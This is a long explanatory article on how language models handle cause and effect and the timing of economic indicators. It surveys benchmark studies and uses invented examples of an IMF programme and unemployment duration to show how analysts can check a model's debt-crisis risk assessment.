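*Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025) reports that Qwen3-32B, a newer, mid-sized reasoning model, scored 32.71 on the test when it answered directly, only slightly above GPT-4. When the researchers had it first turn each list of correlations into a diagram and answer with the diagram in view, its score rose to 48.26. Readers can work out the counts behind these scores from the published percentages.

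| Qwen3-32B on 1,162 questions | Direct answer | Diagram first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid claims accepted, out of 180 | 61 | 118 |
| Invalid claims accepted, out of 982 | 132 | 191 |
| F1 | 32.71 | 48.26 |

Sun and colleagues write that their method substantially reduces false positives, but the model accepted 59 more invalid claims than before. Its score rose because it also found many more of the valid claims. That helps someone who wants to discover causes, but a reader worried about unfounded causal claims in a risk assessment would see more of them.

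The diagrams may have helped so little with invalid claims because they showed which variables were linked but not in which direction. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) had models work out the directions as well, using prompts that follow an established procedure, the PC algorithm, one question at a time. The algorithm links every pair of variables, then removes the links between variables that are independent or become so when a third is held fixed. Next it looks for unrelated variables with a shared effect, which settles the direction of some links, and then it sets the direction of any other link that can point only one way. All five models did better with these steps than with ordinary prompts, and the improvement remained when the problems were reworded or the variables renamed.

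Corr2Cause is harder than an analyst's job because an analyst has dates and background knowledge as well as correlations. But it is easier in other ways, since Jin and colleagues rule out hidden variables and causal loops, and debt crises have both. A loop can form when a crisis leads to a programme whose budget cuts shrink the economy and make the crisis worse.

### When the text mentions the effect first

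Joshi and colleagues studied how the order in which training text mentions events can affect which event a model treats as the cause. They further trained Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on 36,000 short texts about invented events with names like "event12". In one version, every statement mentioned the earlier event first, as in "event3 preceded event12". They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to three statements: that the earlier event caused the later one, that the later one caused the earlier, and that neither caused the other.

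The model favoured the correct cause 92.59% of the time when the test sentence named the two events in the same order as the training text, but only 1.85% of the time when the order was reversed, as in "event12 is caused by event3". After training on sentences like "event12 followed event3", it scored 100% for the matching order and 0% for the reversed one. The model had learned which name comes first in a sentence and almost nothing about time or cause. Versions of Llama 2 with up to ten times as many parameters had the same problem.

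Using the opposite order in just a tenth of the training sentences weakened the habit. The order also varies in real text, so the effect is probably milder outside this experiment, except perhaps for pairs of events that writers nearly always mention in the same order. When the order was fully mixed, the models tended to make a separate mistake, treating whatever happened first as the cause of what followed.

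Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, studied the order of events in the text a model reads, which is closer to what happens when an agent opens a news page. They had models write roughly 2,500 short stories, each based on a known chain of causes. Some stories told the chain from first cause to last effect, and others told it backwards. One backward story begins with a charity fundraiser, then says that a successful wine tasting made it possible and that an art exhibition led to the tasting. The wording makes the causes clear, and members of the research team who had not seen the chains worked them out correctly for 98 of 100 stories.

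GPT-4o answered questions about the forward stories very well but did much worse on the backward ones, where it often named the event mentioned first as the cause. Asking it to reason step by step or showing it worked examples made little difference. Longer stories made the problem worse.

The model also often answered from common sense when the events in a story contradicted it. In one story, a stressful job leads to lost sleep, which makes the character unusually cheerful. An assessment of an unusual country could go wrong in the same way. If many of the articles in a model's training data blame IMF programmes for recessions, the model may blame a programme for a recession that began before it, even when given the dates.

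The researchers removed most of both errors by asking GPT-4o to write out the whole chain of causes in the story and then taking the answer to each question directly from that chain. Accuracy on backward stories rose to the level of forward ones. When they instead gave the model both its chain and the story and asked again, the gain on backward stories disappeared. Yamin and colleagues suggest that building the chain forces the model to work through the whole story, and that seeing the story again brings back the shortcut. The models they tested are old, and current ones may do better on a three-sentence story told backwards. But the remedy takes little work, and an analyst can apply it to any model.

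### Causal questions with the diagram supplied

CLadder, a 2023 test with some of the same makers as Corr2Cause, has 10,112 questions on three levels. The lowest level covers association, such as whether students who drink more coffee score higher. The middle level covers intervention, such as whether making students drink coffee would raise their scores. The highest level covers counterfactuals, such as whether Bob, who drank coffee and got 85%, would have done worse without it. Some questions use nonsense words or absurd causes so that models can't answer from memory.

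The scores have risen a lot. Vamosi and Forkert (2026) report in *CRAwDAD* that GPT-4 got 62.03% right in 2023, or 70.40% with a prompt that set out the steps of causal inference. With similar instructions, two small open reasoning models from 2025 scored higher, Qwen3-32B at 84.16% and a reduced version of DeepSeek-R1 at 78.03%. On counterfactuals they scored 71.53% and 67.94%. An earlier study put OpenAI's o1 at 89% and o3-mini at 92.2%, compared with 94.8% for graduate students, but it used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 were both released after the test, so it may have been in their training data.

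A high score on CLadder is weak evidence that a model will avoid confusing cause with effect, because each question states which variables affect which. The model has to reason from those stated relationships, whereas an analyst first has to find out what causes what.

Vamosi and Forkert also had the two models debate their answers. For each question, one model, chosen at random, answered first and gave a short rationale. The other read this and looked for flaws. If it agreed, the debate ended. Otherwise, the first model could defend or change its answer, and the second had the last word.

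In one question, talent and effort both help students get into elite universities, and the two have a correlation of −0.66 among the students admitted. The task was to decide whether talent affects effort in this group. DeepSeek-R1 answered yes because the correlation was strong. Qwen3 replied that the admission process had created the correlation. A student with less talent needs more effort to get in, so the two are negatively correlated among those admitted even if neither affects the other. DeepSeek-R1 then changed its answer. The same error can occur in a study that includes only countries in crisis. If either a corrupt government or a collapse in export prices can cause a crisis, the two will tend to be negatively correlated in that sample.

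| CLadder accuracy | First answer | After debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, all questions | 78.03% | 87.45% | 9.42 points |
| Qwen3, all questions | 84.16% | 89.41% | 5.25 points |
| DeepSeek-R1, counterfactuals | 67.94% | 80.04% | 12.10 points |
| Qwen3, counterfactuals | 71.53% | 80.35% | 8.82 points |

Each gain is measured against the same model's answer before the debate. This overstates the benefit of debate for DeepSeek-R1, because part of its gain came from debating a better model, Qwen3, which a user could simply have asked instead. The answers after debate were about 3 to 5 points more accurate than those of Qwen3 alone. Even this gain might not come from using two different models, since a second attempt by Qwen3, or a debate between two copies of it, might have done as well. An earlier version of the paper, Vamosi's *CRAwDAD* (2025), lists the debate between copies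 among the experiments there was no time to run.

The models were about as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, so their stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed checking. They were prompted to be confident, which may explain some of this. In 577 cases, the first model gave a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence and the debate corrected it. But confidence also rose when the models agreed, and both were more likely to concede to a confident opponent, so a debate can end with both models more confident in the same wrong answer.

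### Causes in free-form explanations

A multiple-choice or yes-or-no test does not show which causes a model will suggest on its own. Zhu and colleagues' audit of explanations of students' unusual days comes closer to showing this. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, check each explanation against 16 yes-or-no items, and scored the explanation by the share marked "yes". Three items concern causes: naming a cause without evidence, treating things that occurred together as cause and effect, and describing a mechanism that nobody observed. Four concern timing, including whether the explanation has a later event contributing to an earlier one.

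The next table gives the range of average scores across the three sets of student data when the prompt asked only for an explanation. A score of 0.394 for causes means that, on average, 39.4% of the three causal items applied to each explanation, or slightly more than one item.

| Type of overreach | Average score |
|---|---|
| Unsupported causes | 0.295–0.394 |
| Too much confidence | 0.232–0.263 |
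| Unsupported diagnosis, such as anxiety | 0.167–0.220 |
| Ignoring missing data | 0.017–0.035 |
| Errors of timing | almost 0 |

Unsupported causes scored highest in all three sets, although the explanations usually described the day itself correctly. To check the items, two of the researchers separately rated 100 explanations. They agreed on 86.3% of the individual items, but on only 75% of the explanations when judging whether there was any overreach at all. These figures measure agreement between the two researchers, so they don't show how well Claude's ratings match a person's.

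The near absence of timing errors may be only weak evidence that the models rarely reversed cause and effect. They received dated records covering three days, which showed what came first. By contrast, a newspaper archive about a debt crisis covers years, and the dates of the most important events are often vague. Many reversals would also involve no timing error. If a student slept badly and moved little on the same day, an explanation could name either as the cause of the other without getting any date wrong. The audit would count that as an unsupported cause.

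Zhu and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, telling the models to keep to the evidence, separate observation from inference, and express uncertainty where support was weak. This cut the average score across all 16 items from 0.168 to 0.098 in one dataset, with similar reductions in the other two. The effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-5-nano's scores fell by about 60%, while Qwen-2.5's fell by between 6% and 18%. Llama-3.2's scores rose in a few conditions where they had been close to zero.

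Unsupported causes and diagnoses fell more consistently than excessive confidence, even though the prompt also asked for uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such instructions are better at stopping a model from adding claims than at changing how forcefully it writes. This is plausible because a model can obey a ban on unsupported causes by leaving a sentence out, but to avoid excessive confidence it must word every remaining sentence carefully. They also warn that hedging a claim does not supply evidence for it. For example, "This may reflect stress" is still unfounded if the data contain nothing about stress.

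This audit is the only one of these studies that rated free-form explanations, and those explanations did not assess risks. The other experiments used short questions with known answers, mostly about letters, numbered events or invented stories. None of the studies measured how often a model swaps cause and effect in a risk assessment. Researchers could run a more direct test with EpiQAL, the epidemiology benchmark, by counting how often models choose the wrong options labelled as reversing cause and effect. For now, the claim that risk assessments contain such reversals often enough to be worth checking for is inferred from simpler tasks. The checks below are based more on ordinary causal reasoning than on trials of the checks themselves.

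### Checking the claim about the IMF

The first step is to date the start of each event. Suppose an analyst finds 12 past debt crises in countries that had IMF programmes, and defines the start of a crisis as the first month when the government could no longer sell bonds abroad. In 11 of the 12, that month came before the programme. A programme cannot start a crisis that is already under way, so at most one of the 12 programmes can have caused its country's crisis. Even that programme may not have caused the crisis, since one event can come before another without causing it.

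The analyst should define the start of a programme and the meaning of "crisis" before counting. A programme can have effects before it officially begins, because investors react to rumours of talks, so the analyst should date it from the first public report of negotiations and check whether the count is still 11. The definition of "crisis" matters even more. In the invented country, the government lost access to the bond market in March 2025 and the IMF approved its loan in January 2026, so the programme did not start the trouble. But the forecast is about a default, which has not happened yet. Any default would come after the programme began, so the dates could not rule out that the programme contributed to it.

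A model can compile the dates, with a source for each. Yamin and colleagues' results suggest having it list the dated events first, then asking it to work out their order from the list without the articles.

The next step is to write out the reverse explanation, that the debt crisis led the government to seek the programme, and a common cause, such as a downturn that cut tax revenue, making the debt harder to pay and leading the government to turn to the IMF. Writing these down guards against the habit of collecting evidence only for the original explanation.

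The analyst then has to name an observation that would differ depending on which explanation is true. The higher default rate among countries with programmes doesn't help, because all the explanations predict it. Comparing countries with similar downturns is more informative. The figures in this table are invented.

| Countries that defaulted | With a programme | Without a programme |
|---|---|---|
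| Severe downturn | 20 of 40 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Mild downturn or none | 3 of 30 (10%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| All countries | 23 of 70 (33%) | 17 of 130 (13%) |

Overall, countries with programmes default two and a half times as often as those without, but among countries with similar downturns the default rates are the same. The gap in the bottom row arises because most countries in a severe downturn have a programme and most others do not. If programmes did cause defaults, the rates in the upper rows would normally differ too. Real data would be less tidy, and two severe downturns can differ in ways that the analyst has not measured. If the IMF tends to lend to the worst cases within each row, for example, a helpful programme could look ineffective or even damaging.

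The last step is to ask what an intervention would change. If the programme is driving the crisis, ending it should make a default less likely. The analyst can ask the model for the probability of default if the programme continues, and again if the IMF withdrew next month for reasons unrelated to the country. The prompt has to include that reason because programmes usually end early when a government has missed its targets, and such a government is more likely to default anyway. Without the reason, the model might answer a question from CLadder's lowest level, about what tends to happen in countries that lose their programmes, instead of the analyst's question, which is from the middle level.

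Suppose the model's forecast is 60% if the programme continues and 75% if the IMF withdraws. These numbers imply that the programme reduces the risk, which contradicts the model's own sentence. The model may be wrong about both numbers, so they are not evidence about the country, but the sentence and the numbers cannot both be right.

Dividing the programme into its parts also helps. The loan gives the government money to pay its creditors, while the accompanying budget cuts may shrink the economy and tax revenue. The model could estimate the risk with the same loan but smaller cuts. Separating events by date also deals with the causal loop that Corr2Cause leaves out. The loss of access to the bond market in 2025 led to the programme of January 2026, which may have deepened the recession later that year. Each of these one-way causal claims needs its own evidence.

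A corrected version of the sentence could read:

> The government lost access to the bond market in March 2025, ten months before the IMF approved its loan, so the programme did not start the crisis. The programme's budget cuts may be deepening the recession, but the loan also makes it easier for the government to pay its creditors.

In the earlier example of double counting, the correction also lowers the probability from 87% to 69%, because the programme no longer counts as a separate cause. The 69% still includes the lengthening spells of unemployment as a new warning.

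## Checking whether an indicator comes before or after the event

The invented assessment also names a sign to watch: "The lengthening average duration of unemployment is an early warning of recession." The average duration may well be rising in this country, but it usually starts to rise after a recession has begun, so the increase would come too late to warn anyone.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

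Economists classify indicators by when they turn, meaning when they stop rising and start to fall, or the reverse. For the United States, they compare these turns with the business-cycle peaks and troughs dated by a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research. The encyclopedia entry *Lagging, Leading, And Coincident Indicators* calls an indicator leading if it generally turns before these dates, coincident if around them, and lagging if after them.

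The Conference Board, a business membership organisation, combines the indicators in each class into an index. The leading and coincident lists in the table come from the Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index November 2025*. The lagging index has seven components, and the table shows the four that pushed it up in January 2022, according to the *Leading Economic Index January 2022 Technical Notes* (2022).

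| Class | Components |
|---|---|
| Leading | Weekly hours in manufacturing; new claims for unemployment insurance; new orders for consumer goods and materials; a survey index of new orders; new orders for capital goods, excluding defence and aircraft; building permits for housing; share prices; a credit index; the gap between long and short interest rates; consumers' expectations |
| Coincident | Payroll employment; personal income, excluding transfer payments; manufacturing and trade sales; industrial production |
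| Lagging (four of seven) | Average duration of unemployment; change in the price of services; business loans; consumer credit relative to income |

The job market has leading, coincident and lagging indicators. New claims for unemployment insurance rise when employers start laying people off, payroll employment falls once layoffs exceed hiring, and the average spell of unemployment lengthens later. The average can even fall at first. Suppose 100 people have been out of work for an average of 20 weeks, and 50 more lost their jobs a week ago. The average drops to (100 × 20 + 50 × 1)/150 = 13.7 weeks. If nobody finds work and nobody else loses a job, the average takes more than six weeks to return to 20. An analyst who relied on it would see an improvement just as the recession started.

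The average also lags behind recoveries. In January 2022, 21 months after the pandemic recession ended, shorter spells of unemployment were still the largest contributor to the rise in the lagging index.

These classes describe what usually happens. The leading index turns about seven months before the economy does, according to the Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index May 2026* (2026), but it can give a false alarm. In December 2022, the Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Declined Again in November* (2022) projected a recession starting around the beginning of 2023, but none came that year. Coincident indicators match recession dates partly because they are among the data used to determine those dates, as the Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index September 2025* (2025) explains.

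Whether an indicator is leading or lagging also depends on what it is supposed to predict. American petrol stocks, for example, fall when drivers and exporters take more fuel than refiners and importers supply, so a fall is evidence of past demand. On 8 April 2026, the US government reported that stocks had fallen by 1.589 million barrels in the week to 3 April, compared with an expected 1.4 million. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes fuel stocks as a lagged indicator of supply and demand, but also treats this report as a clue to the March inflation figure, published two days later. Prices had already risen in March, so the report could help to predict the official figure but not the price rise itself.

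A lagging series can form part of a leading one. NDR's *Indexes of Leading, Coincident and Lagging Indicators (Monthly % Changes)*, a guide from an investment research firm, describes the ratio of the coincident index to the lagging index as an alternative leading index. If the coincident index grows by 0.3% a month and the lagging index by 0.2%, the ratio rises. If the coincident index's growth then slows to 0.1% while the lagging index's stays at 0.2%, the ratio starts to fall although the economy is still growing.

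### Turning late and being published late

An indicator can reach readers late because it changes some time after the event, because its publisher takes time to release it, or both. Figures for existing-home sales have both delays. The National Association of Realtors counts a sale when it closes, typically 30 to 60 days after the buyer signs the contract, and publishes each month's total around the 20th of the next month.

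Suppose a home buyer signs a contract on 10 March and the sale closes 45 days later, on 24 April. If sales are counted at closing, this one goes into the April total, which comes out 26 days later, on 20 May. The total delay is 71 days, and faster publication could remove at most 26 of them. The US Census Bureau counts the sale of a new home when the buyer signs, so a new-home contract signed on 10 March would go into the March total and appear around 25 April, after 46 days.

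Gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of the economy, changes direction when the economy does, but the first estimate comes out about a month after the quarter ends. If output starts falling on 1 January, the first official figure to include the fall appears at the end of April. A nowcast, an estimate of a current or just-ended period's figure made before the official release, can shorten this wait but can't make a series turn earlier.

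Later revisions can also make an indicator look more useful than it was. The Conference Board first reported that its coincident index had risen by 0.2% in August 2025, then revised this to no change a month later. Anyone who tests the index on the revised data will find a pause in August that the first release did not show.

### Evidence on how models handle timing

A model can present a lagging measure as a warning, as in the invented assessment. It can also keep using an old value after the news has changed, or miss a turning point in a series. None of the studies discussed here measures how often models present lagging measures as warnings, so the case for checking rests on related evidence.

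To test whether a model can tell leading indicators from others, researchers could ask it for early warning signs of a recession in a particular country and count how many of its answers are coincident or lagging indicators. This would be more informative than asking it to classify the Conference Board's indicators, which would mostly test its memory because the lists are easy to find online.

The study closest to this subject is *LLM as a Risk Manager* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which examined which of two events moves first, using daily prices from 554 economics markets on Kalshi. It used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one market's past prices improve predictions of another market's prices beyond what that second market's own past prices can do. Such a search produces many false leads. With 100 active markets, there are 4,950 pairs, and testing each pair in both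 directions at five delays takes 49,500 tests. Even if no market led any other, about 495 of these tests would pass at the 1% level by chance.

In each period, the researchers took the 100 strongest pairs and had GPT-5-nano, a small model, rerank them by whether a plausible mechanism connected the first event to the second. They then simulated trades based on the top 20. The average loss on a losing trade was $347, down from $649 with the statistical ranking alone, and total profit was $12,500, up from $4,100.

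This suggests that a model can help discard implausible links, but it is little evidence about whether the model can tell a leading indicator from a lagging one. GPT-5-nano could move a pair down the list but not reverse its direction, and a profitable trade doesn't prove that the direction was right. The published averages also imply only about 70 trades for each method, so the rise in winning trades from 51.4% to 54.5% could easily be due to chance. Look-ahead leakage is also possible because the markets went back to 2021.

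Putting known events in order is a simpler task. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman, 2025) asked GPT-4.1 to order only events it had already dated to the correct year. GPT-4.1 put every pair in the right order, but only 45% of lists of five events, 10% of lists of ten and none of the lists of twenty. Most of its mistakes were small, and its order for the longer lists still had a correlation of 0.96 with the true order. GPT-5 made no ordering mistakes at any list length with a medium or high amount of reasoning.

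Current models can therefore probably sort a list of dates. Choosing which dates to sort is harder, because an indicator turns on one date and its publisher reports the turn on another. The study also had models select the items that met a condition and then order them. Most failures came from the selection, so it may be safer to have a model choose the relevant indicators in one step and order them in another.

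Models may also know much about how economic variables are related. In *The Economic Logic of Large Language Models*, Czasonis, Song and Turkington (2026) asked models to infer economic growth from hypothetical values of other variables. State Street's summary, *Economic Logic of LLMs* (2026), reports that actual growth differed significantly between the cases where the models predicted positive growth and those where they predicted negative growth. The difference was not significant for two statistical models. But the data ran from 1980 to early 2024, so the language models may have recognised some of the periods, and the study is an investment firm's own research. Inferring growth from other variables also does not require knowing which variable changes direction first.

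Ganum and Atashbar's IMF working paper *How Effectively Can Current LLMs Analyze Macrofinancial Issues?* (2026) tested GPT models on a task closer to an analyst's reading. The models reviewed how well the IMF's regular reports on member countries covered the links between finance and the wider economy. For reports from 2024, the more advanced models matched IMF economists on 76% to 81% of yes-or-no questions and were 71% to 75% accurate on ratings. They had more trouble with open-ended questions.

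The models' ratings were higher and less varied than the economists', which the paper calls an optimistic bias. But the models were rating the reports' coverage, so this does not show that they were too optimistic about the economies. Their stated confidence averaged 81% to 88%. In repeated runs they gave the same yes-or-no answer 93% of the time, more often than they agreed with the economists. The study did not test the timing of indicators, but it suggests that a model is more reliable at finding whether a country report mentions falling reserves than at judging what the fall means.

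### Live estimates of American indicators

LiveMacroEval, a test run by Zhao and colleagues, provides better evidence on old values and turning points. In it, agents estimate American economic figures before their official release. The test covered 16 indicators, including inflation, GDP, employment and home sales, with releases from 1 December 2025 to 5 May 2026. Four agents with web search, running on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-80B, gave a new estimate every hour. Because nobody had published the figures yet, the agents could not have memorised them.

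The researchers compared the agents with the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists. They also needed to combine errors in inflation with errors in home sales. To do this, they used releases from 2010 to 2025 to estimate how much a surprise in each indicator, relative to the consensus, moves American share prices within minutes. An agent's estimate then implies a price movement, and the score is

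score = (C − A)/(C + A),

where A is the sum of the squared differences between the movements implied by the agent's estimates and the actual movements. C is the same sum for the consensus, which always implies no movement. A score of 0 matches the consensus, and a positive score beats it.

GPT-5 scored +0.004, which means its squared error was about 0.8% lower than the consensus forecast's. The margin of uncertainty included zero, so this was a tie. Qwen3-235B scored −0.028, Claude −0.029 and Qwen3-80B −0.122. A simple statistical forecast based on each indicator's own past values scored −0.118.

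A tie with professional economists is a good result, but it may not last. Inflation makes up about a third of the score's weight, and the test included only five inflation releases. GPT-5's score fell to −0.017 when the researchers used the median of each agent's estimates from the day before a release instead of the last estimate. In a later test, which mainly examined whether a separate verifier helps, GPT-5 scored −0.118 on releases from July and August 2026.

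Copying does not seem to explain the tie. Some free websites publish consensus figures, and GPT-5 sometimes cited such sites. But the four agents' final estimates typically differed from the consensus by 0.42 of a normal-sized surprise and did not move closer to it as the release approached.

The agents did worst when a series suddenly reversed. The table shows the three clearest cases, as percentage changes from the previous month.

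| | Durable goods orders, February | Industrial production, March | Retail sales, March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figure | −1.4 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Bloomberg consensus | −1.2 | +0.1 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | −0.50 | +0.30 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.25 | +0.19 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.50 | +0.20 | +0.60 |
| Qwen3-80B | +0.89 | +0.15 | +0.60 |

In each case, all four agents erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts would not have removed the error. Zhao and colleagues attribute this shared error to the agents staying close to the recent trend. The professionals also predicted growth in industrial production when it fell, so the errors were partly due to the difficulty of the task. These are single-month reversals, and the test was too short to show whether agents can spot the start of a recession.

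Qwen3-235B gave the clearest example of an outdated estimate that did not change. It estimated unemployment at 3.9% for both months scored, while the actual rate was 4.3% to 4.4%. Repeating the previous month's official figure would have been more accurate. An outdated estimate can also give the wrong direction. If the consensus is 4.4%, an estimate fixed at 3.9% implies that unemployment will be lower than expected, whatever the news. Across all indicators, Qwen3-235B's estimates implied the right direction for share prices only 38.8% of the time, weighted by the size of the price movement, compared with 50% for random guessing.

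### The March 2026 inflation figure

An oil shock at the end of February 2026 raised American energy prices in March. Official figures published on 10 April put inflation over the year to March at 3.3%. Petrol prices had risen by 21.2% in a month. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was only 2.6%.

The next table shows the agents' hourly estimates in the week before the news of 8 April, and their last estimates before the release. The spread is the width of the range containing the middle half of each agent's estimates.

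| Agent | Median, 2–7 April | Spread | Last estimate | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.50% | 0.40 points | 3.30% | 0.00 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.65% | 0.25 points | 3.42% | +0.12 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.10% | 0.10 points | 3.20% | −0.10 points |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.65% | 0.05 points | 2.70% | −0.60 points |

Qwen3-80B's estimates varied the least of the four models' and were the furthest from the true value. They stayed between 2.60% and 2.70% throughout, close to core inflation, because the model failed to update for the change in energy prices. Someone who repeated the question and took the small spread as a sign of certainty would have trusted the worst estimate.

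A steady estimate can also be accurate, though. Qwen3-235B's estimates varied almost as little and were nearly right all week, so a user could not have judged from the spread alone which of the two agents to believe. The user would have had to ask each agent for its assumptions about petrol prices.

GPT-5's perfect final estimate also makes it look more reliable than it was. The researchers simulated betting $1 every hour on the range of values that contained an agent's current estimate. On the March figure, GPT-5 lost $86.50 of the $128 it staked, because it kept changing its estimate and often went back to 2.4%, the previous month's inflation rate. Qwen3-80B lost all $128.

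GPT-5's inflation estimates jumped to around 3% on 8 April, but the cause is uncertain. The fuel report came out that morning, and the minutes of the Federal Reserve's March meeting came out that afternoon. Both pointed to higher inflation, and Zhao and colleagues link the jump to them. As a check, they note that petrol made up about 2.9% of the price index. If petrol alone raised the overall estimate by 0.3 points, GPT-5 must have raised its estimate of petrol inflation by 0.3/0.0289 = 10.4 points. Petrol prices actually rose 18.9% over the year, which they consider to be of the same order of magnitude.

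This is weak support because it compares a change in a forecast with a full year's price rise. Petrol stocks had fallen by only 0.19 million barrels more than expected, which seems too little to justify such a large change. The researchers also did not record what the agents searched for, so GPT-5 may have responded to something else, such as news about prices at petrol stations.

Qwen3-235B made the opposite error a month earlier. On 4 March, it responded to the oil shock by raising its estimate for February to at least 2.7%. The shock had come too late to affect February's prices much, and the official figure was 2.4%. Of these cases, this one is the closest to the error in the unemployment line, because the agent applied the right news to the wrong month.

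### Slow updating in other forecasts

ChatGPT's forecasts also contained old values. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, asked it to forecast American inflation in real time and found the forecasts "largely inaccurate and stale". When prompts set the forecasts in the past instead, they were about as good as those from established methods, so a user who relied on that kind of test would have expected far too much of the real-time forecasts.

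*EvolveCast*, a test of how models revise probabilities, also found slow updating. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) made 1,613 pairs, each matching a Metaculus question with a news item. A model forecast each question twice, first without the news and then with the title and headline of one article. The researchers compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast. If the community went from 60% to 65%, for example, a model that went from 60% to 55% had moved in the wrong direction. They report that models often moved in the right direction but by much too little.

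The finding about the size of the changes is less certain. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that the main text of the *EvolveCast* paper does not directly compare how much the models and the people changed their estimates. The models also rated probability in whole steps from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change from 60% to 65%. The people may have read far more than one headline, in which case a smaller change could have been reasonable for the model. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and are now old.

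Newer models can revise their explanations as news arrives. Li and colleagues showed models only what was public at each of 11 points in the 2026 Middle East conflict, and the models' accounts shifted from rapid containment to a longer war. The models updated to some extent, but the study doesn't show whether they changed their probabilities by the right amount.

### Checking the unemployment line

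The analyst first has to name the target and its date. "Recession" in the invented line could mean the month when output starts to fall or the official announcement, which might come much later. Suppose the target is the start of the fall, which revised figures now place in July 2025.

The next step is to list when each indicator turned and when its publisher reported the turn. In this country, the average spell of unemployment shortened from 20 weeks to 18 during the autumn because newly unemployed people joined the total. It began to lengthen in January 2026, and the statistics office published the January figure in mid-March, eight and a half months after output began to fall. A model can compile this list too, if it keeps the two kinds of date in separate columns.

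One recession could be unusual, so the analyst should also compare the indicator with output over a longer period. They can calculate the correlation between the indicator in quarter t and the fall in output in quarter t + k, for several values of k. The indicator tends to lead if the correlation is strongest when k is positive, and to lag if it is strongest when k is negative.

| When output fell | k | Correlation with longer unemployment spells | Correlation with rising unemployment claims |
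|---|---|---|---|
| Two quarters earlier | −2 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| One quarter earlier | −1 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Same quarter | 0 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| One quarter later | +1 | −0.08 | 0.55 |
| Two quarters later | +2 | −0.03 | 0.30 |

Longer spells of unemployment mostly come two quarters after a fall in output, while new claims tend to rise one quarter before it. The analyst should compare changes instead of levels, because two series that both grow over time will be correlated at almost any time shift. Trying many shifts and keeping the best one also exaggerates the relationship, so the result needs checking on years that weren't used to choose the shift. Most quarters contain no turning point, so a correlation may mainly reflect ordinary times, and looking at each past recession separately is also useful. Even a reliable lead would not show that the indicator causes the recession.

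The analyst then has to check which figures a forecaster could have seen at the time. A lead of three months becomes two and a half if the figures come out two weeks late, and a lead of one month is useless if they take two months to appear. On 1 January 2026, the latest published figure for the duration of unemployment covered October, when spells of unemployment were still getting shorter. Someone using it as a warning sign would have been reassured six months into the recession. This check has to use the figures as first published, not the revised ones.

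The same dates help to catch outdated figures. For every figure in an assessment, the analyst can record the period it covers and ask the model what has happened since. If the assessment uses inflation for February and energy prices jumped in March, the answer should show how the estimate allows for the jump. The analyst can also remove the latest news and ask for the estimate again. If the news was important but the estimate stays the same, that needs an explanation.

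The invented assessment is about a debt crisis, however, and an indicator that lags a recession could still lead a default. If governments in this position usually default a year or more after output starts to fall, spells of unemployment would often lengthen before the default. To check whether this helps predict default once the downturn is known, the analyst can use the same method as for the IMF programme and compare default rates among countries in similar downturns, with and without longer spells of unemployment.

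For the invented country, the line could become:

> Output has been falling since July 2025. Spells of unemployment began to lengthen in January 2026, which fits a recession that had already started. An early sign of a default would be that the central bank's foreign-currency reserves don't cover the bond payments due over the next six months.

The suggestion about reserves needs the same checks, including how often reserves ran low before past defaults and how quickly the central bank publishes the figures.

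In the earlier example of double counting, dropping longer spells of unemployment as a separate warning lowers the probability from 69% to 43%. The analyst should not put the 43% through the recalibration formula that turned 85% into 60%, because that formula came from the model's earlier forecasts, which may have contained the same double counting. Using it here would lower the probability further, to 35%, and could correct the same error twice.

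## Why a model seldom rejects its own assessment

In the invented example, an analyst found the errors by dating events, comparing cases and going back to the sources. Telling the model to "check your work" takes far less effort and sometimes helps a lot, but it is least likely to help when the assessment rests on a false premise that nothing in the text contradicts.

### From draft to delivery

In a single-model system, one model writes the assessment, and no other model or person checks it before it reaches the reader. The model gathers material, or relies on what it learned in training, and then writes a draft. If someone asks for a check, the model receives the question, its notes, the draft and the request as one long text, which it continues. The system then delivers the latest version.

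Suppose the model read on a web page that the country had never defaulted, when in fact it had done so in 1998 and 2011. The model could have caught the error during its research by opening a second source, but it had no reason to doubt the first. While drafting, it could have compared the claim with its other notes, but none of them mentioned an earlier default, so it called the crisis "unprecedented". During the review, the model passed the claim because the draft agreed with the notes, and nobody checked it again at delivery.

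Suppose a draft gives an 85% chance of default, but the probabilities for its three default levels add up to 60%. A review has a fair chance of catching this, because all these numbers are in the text. A model reviewing its own work is less likely to catch an error that comes from a gap in its knowledge. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, calls self-critique circular and points out that the model's own feedback cannot supply the missing knowledge.

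A model's own draft can also keep it from rejecting its assessment. After arguing for seven paragraphs that a borrower will default, the model may be more likely to add an eighth than to retract the claim. It can also mistake a fluent argument for a well-supported one.

### Early tests

Several early studies reported that models improved their answers greatly by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop the review, so a model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In a multiple-choice test, being asked to review an answer also reveals to the model that the option it chose is wrong. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without this help.

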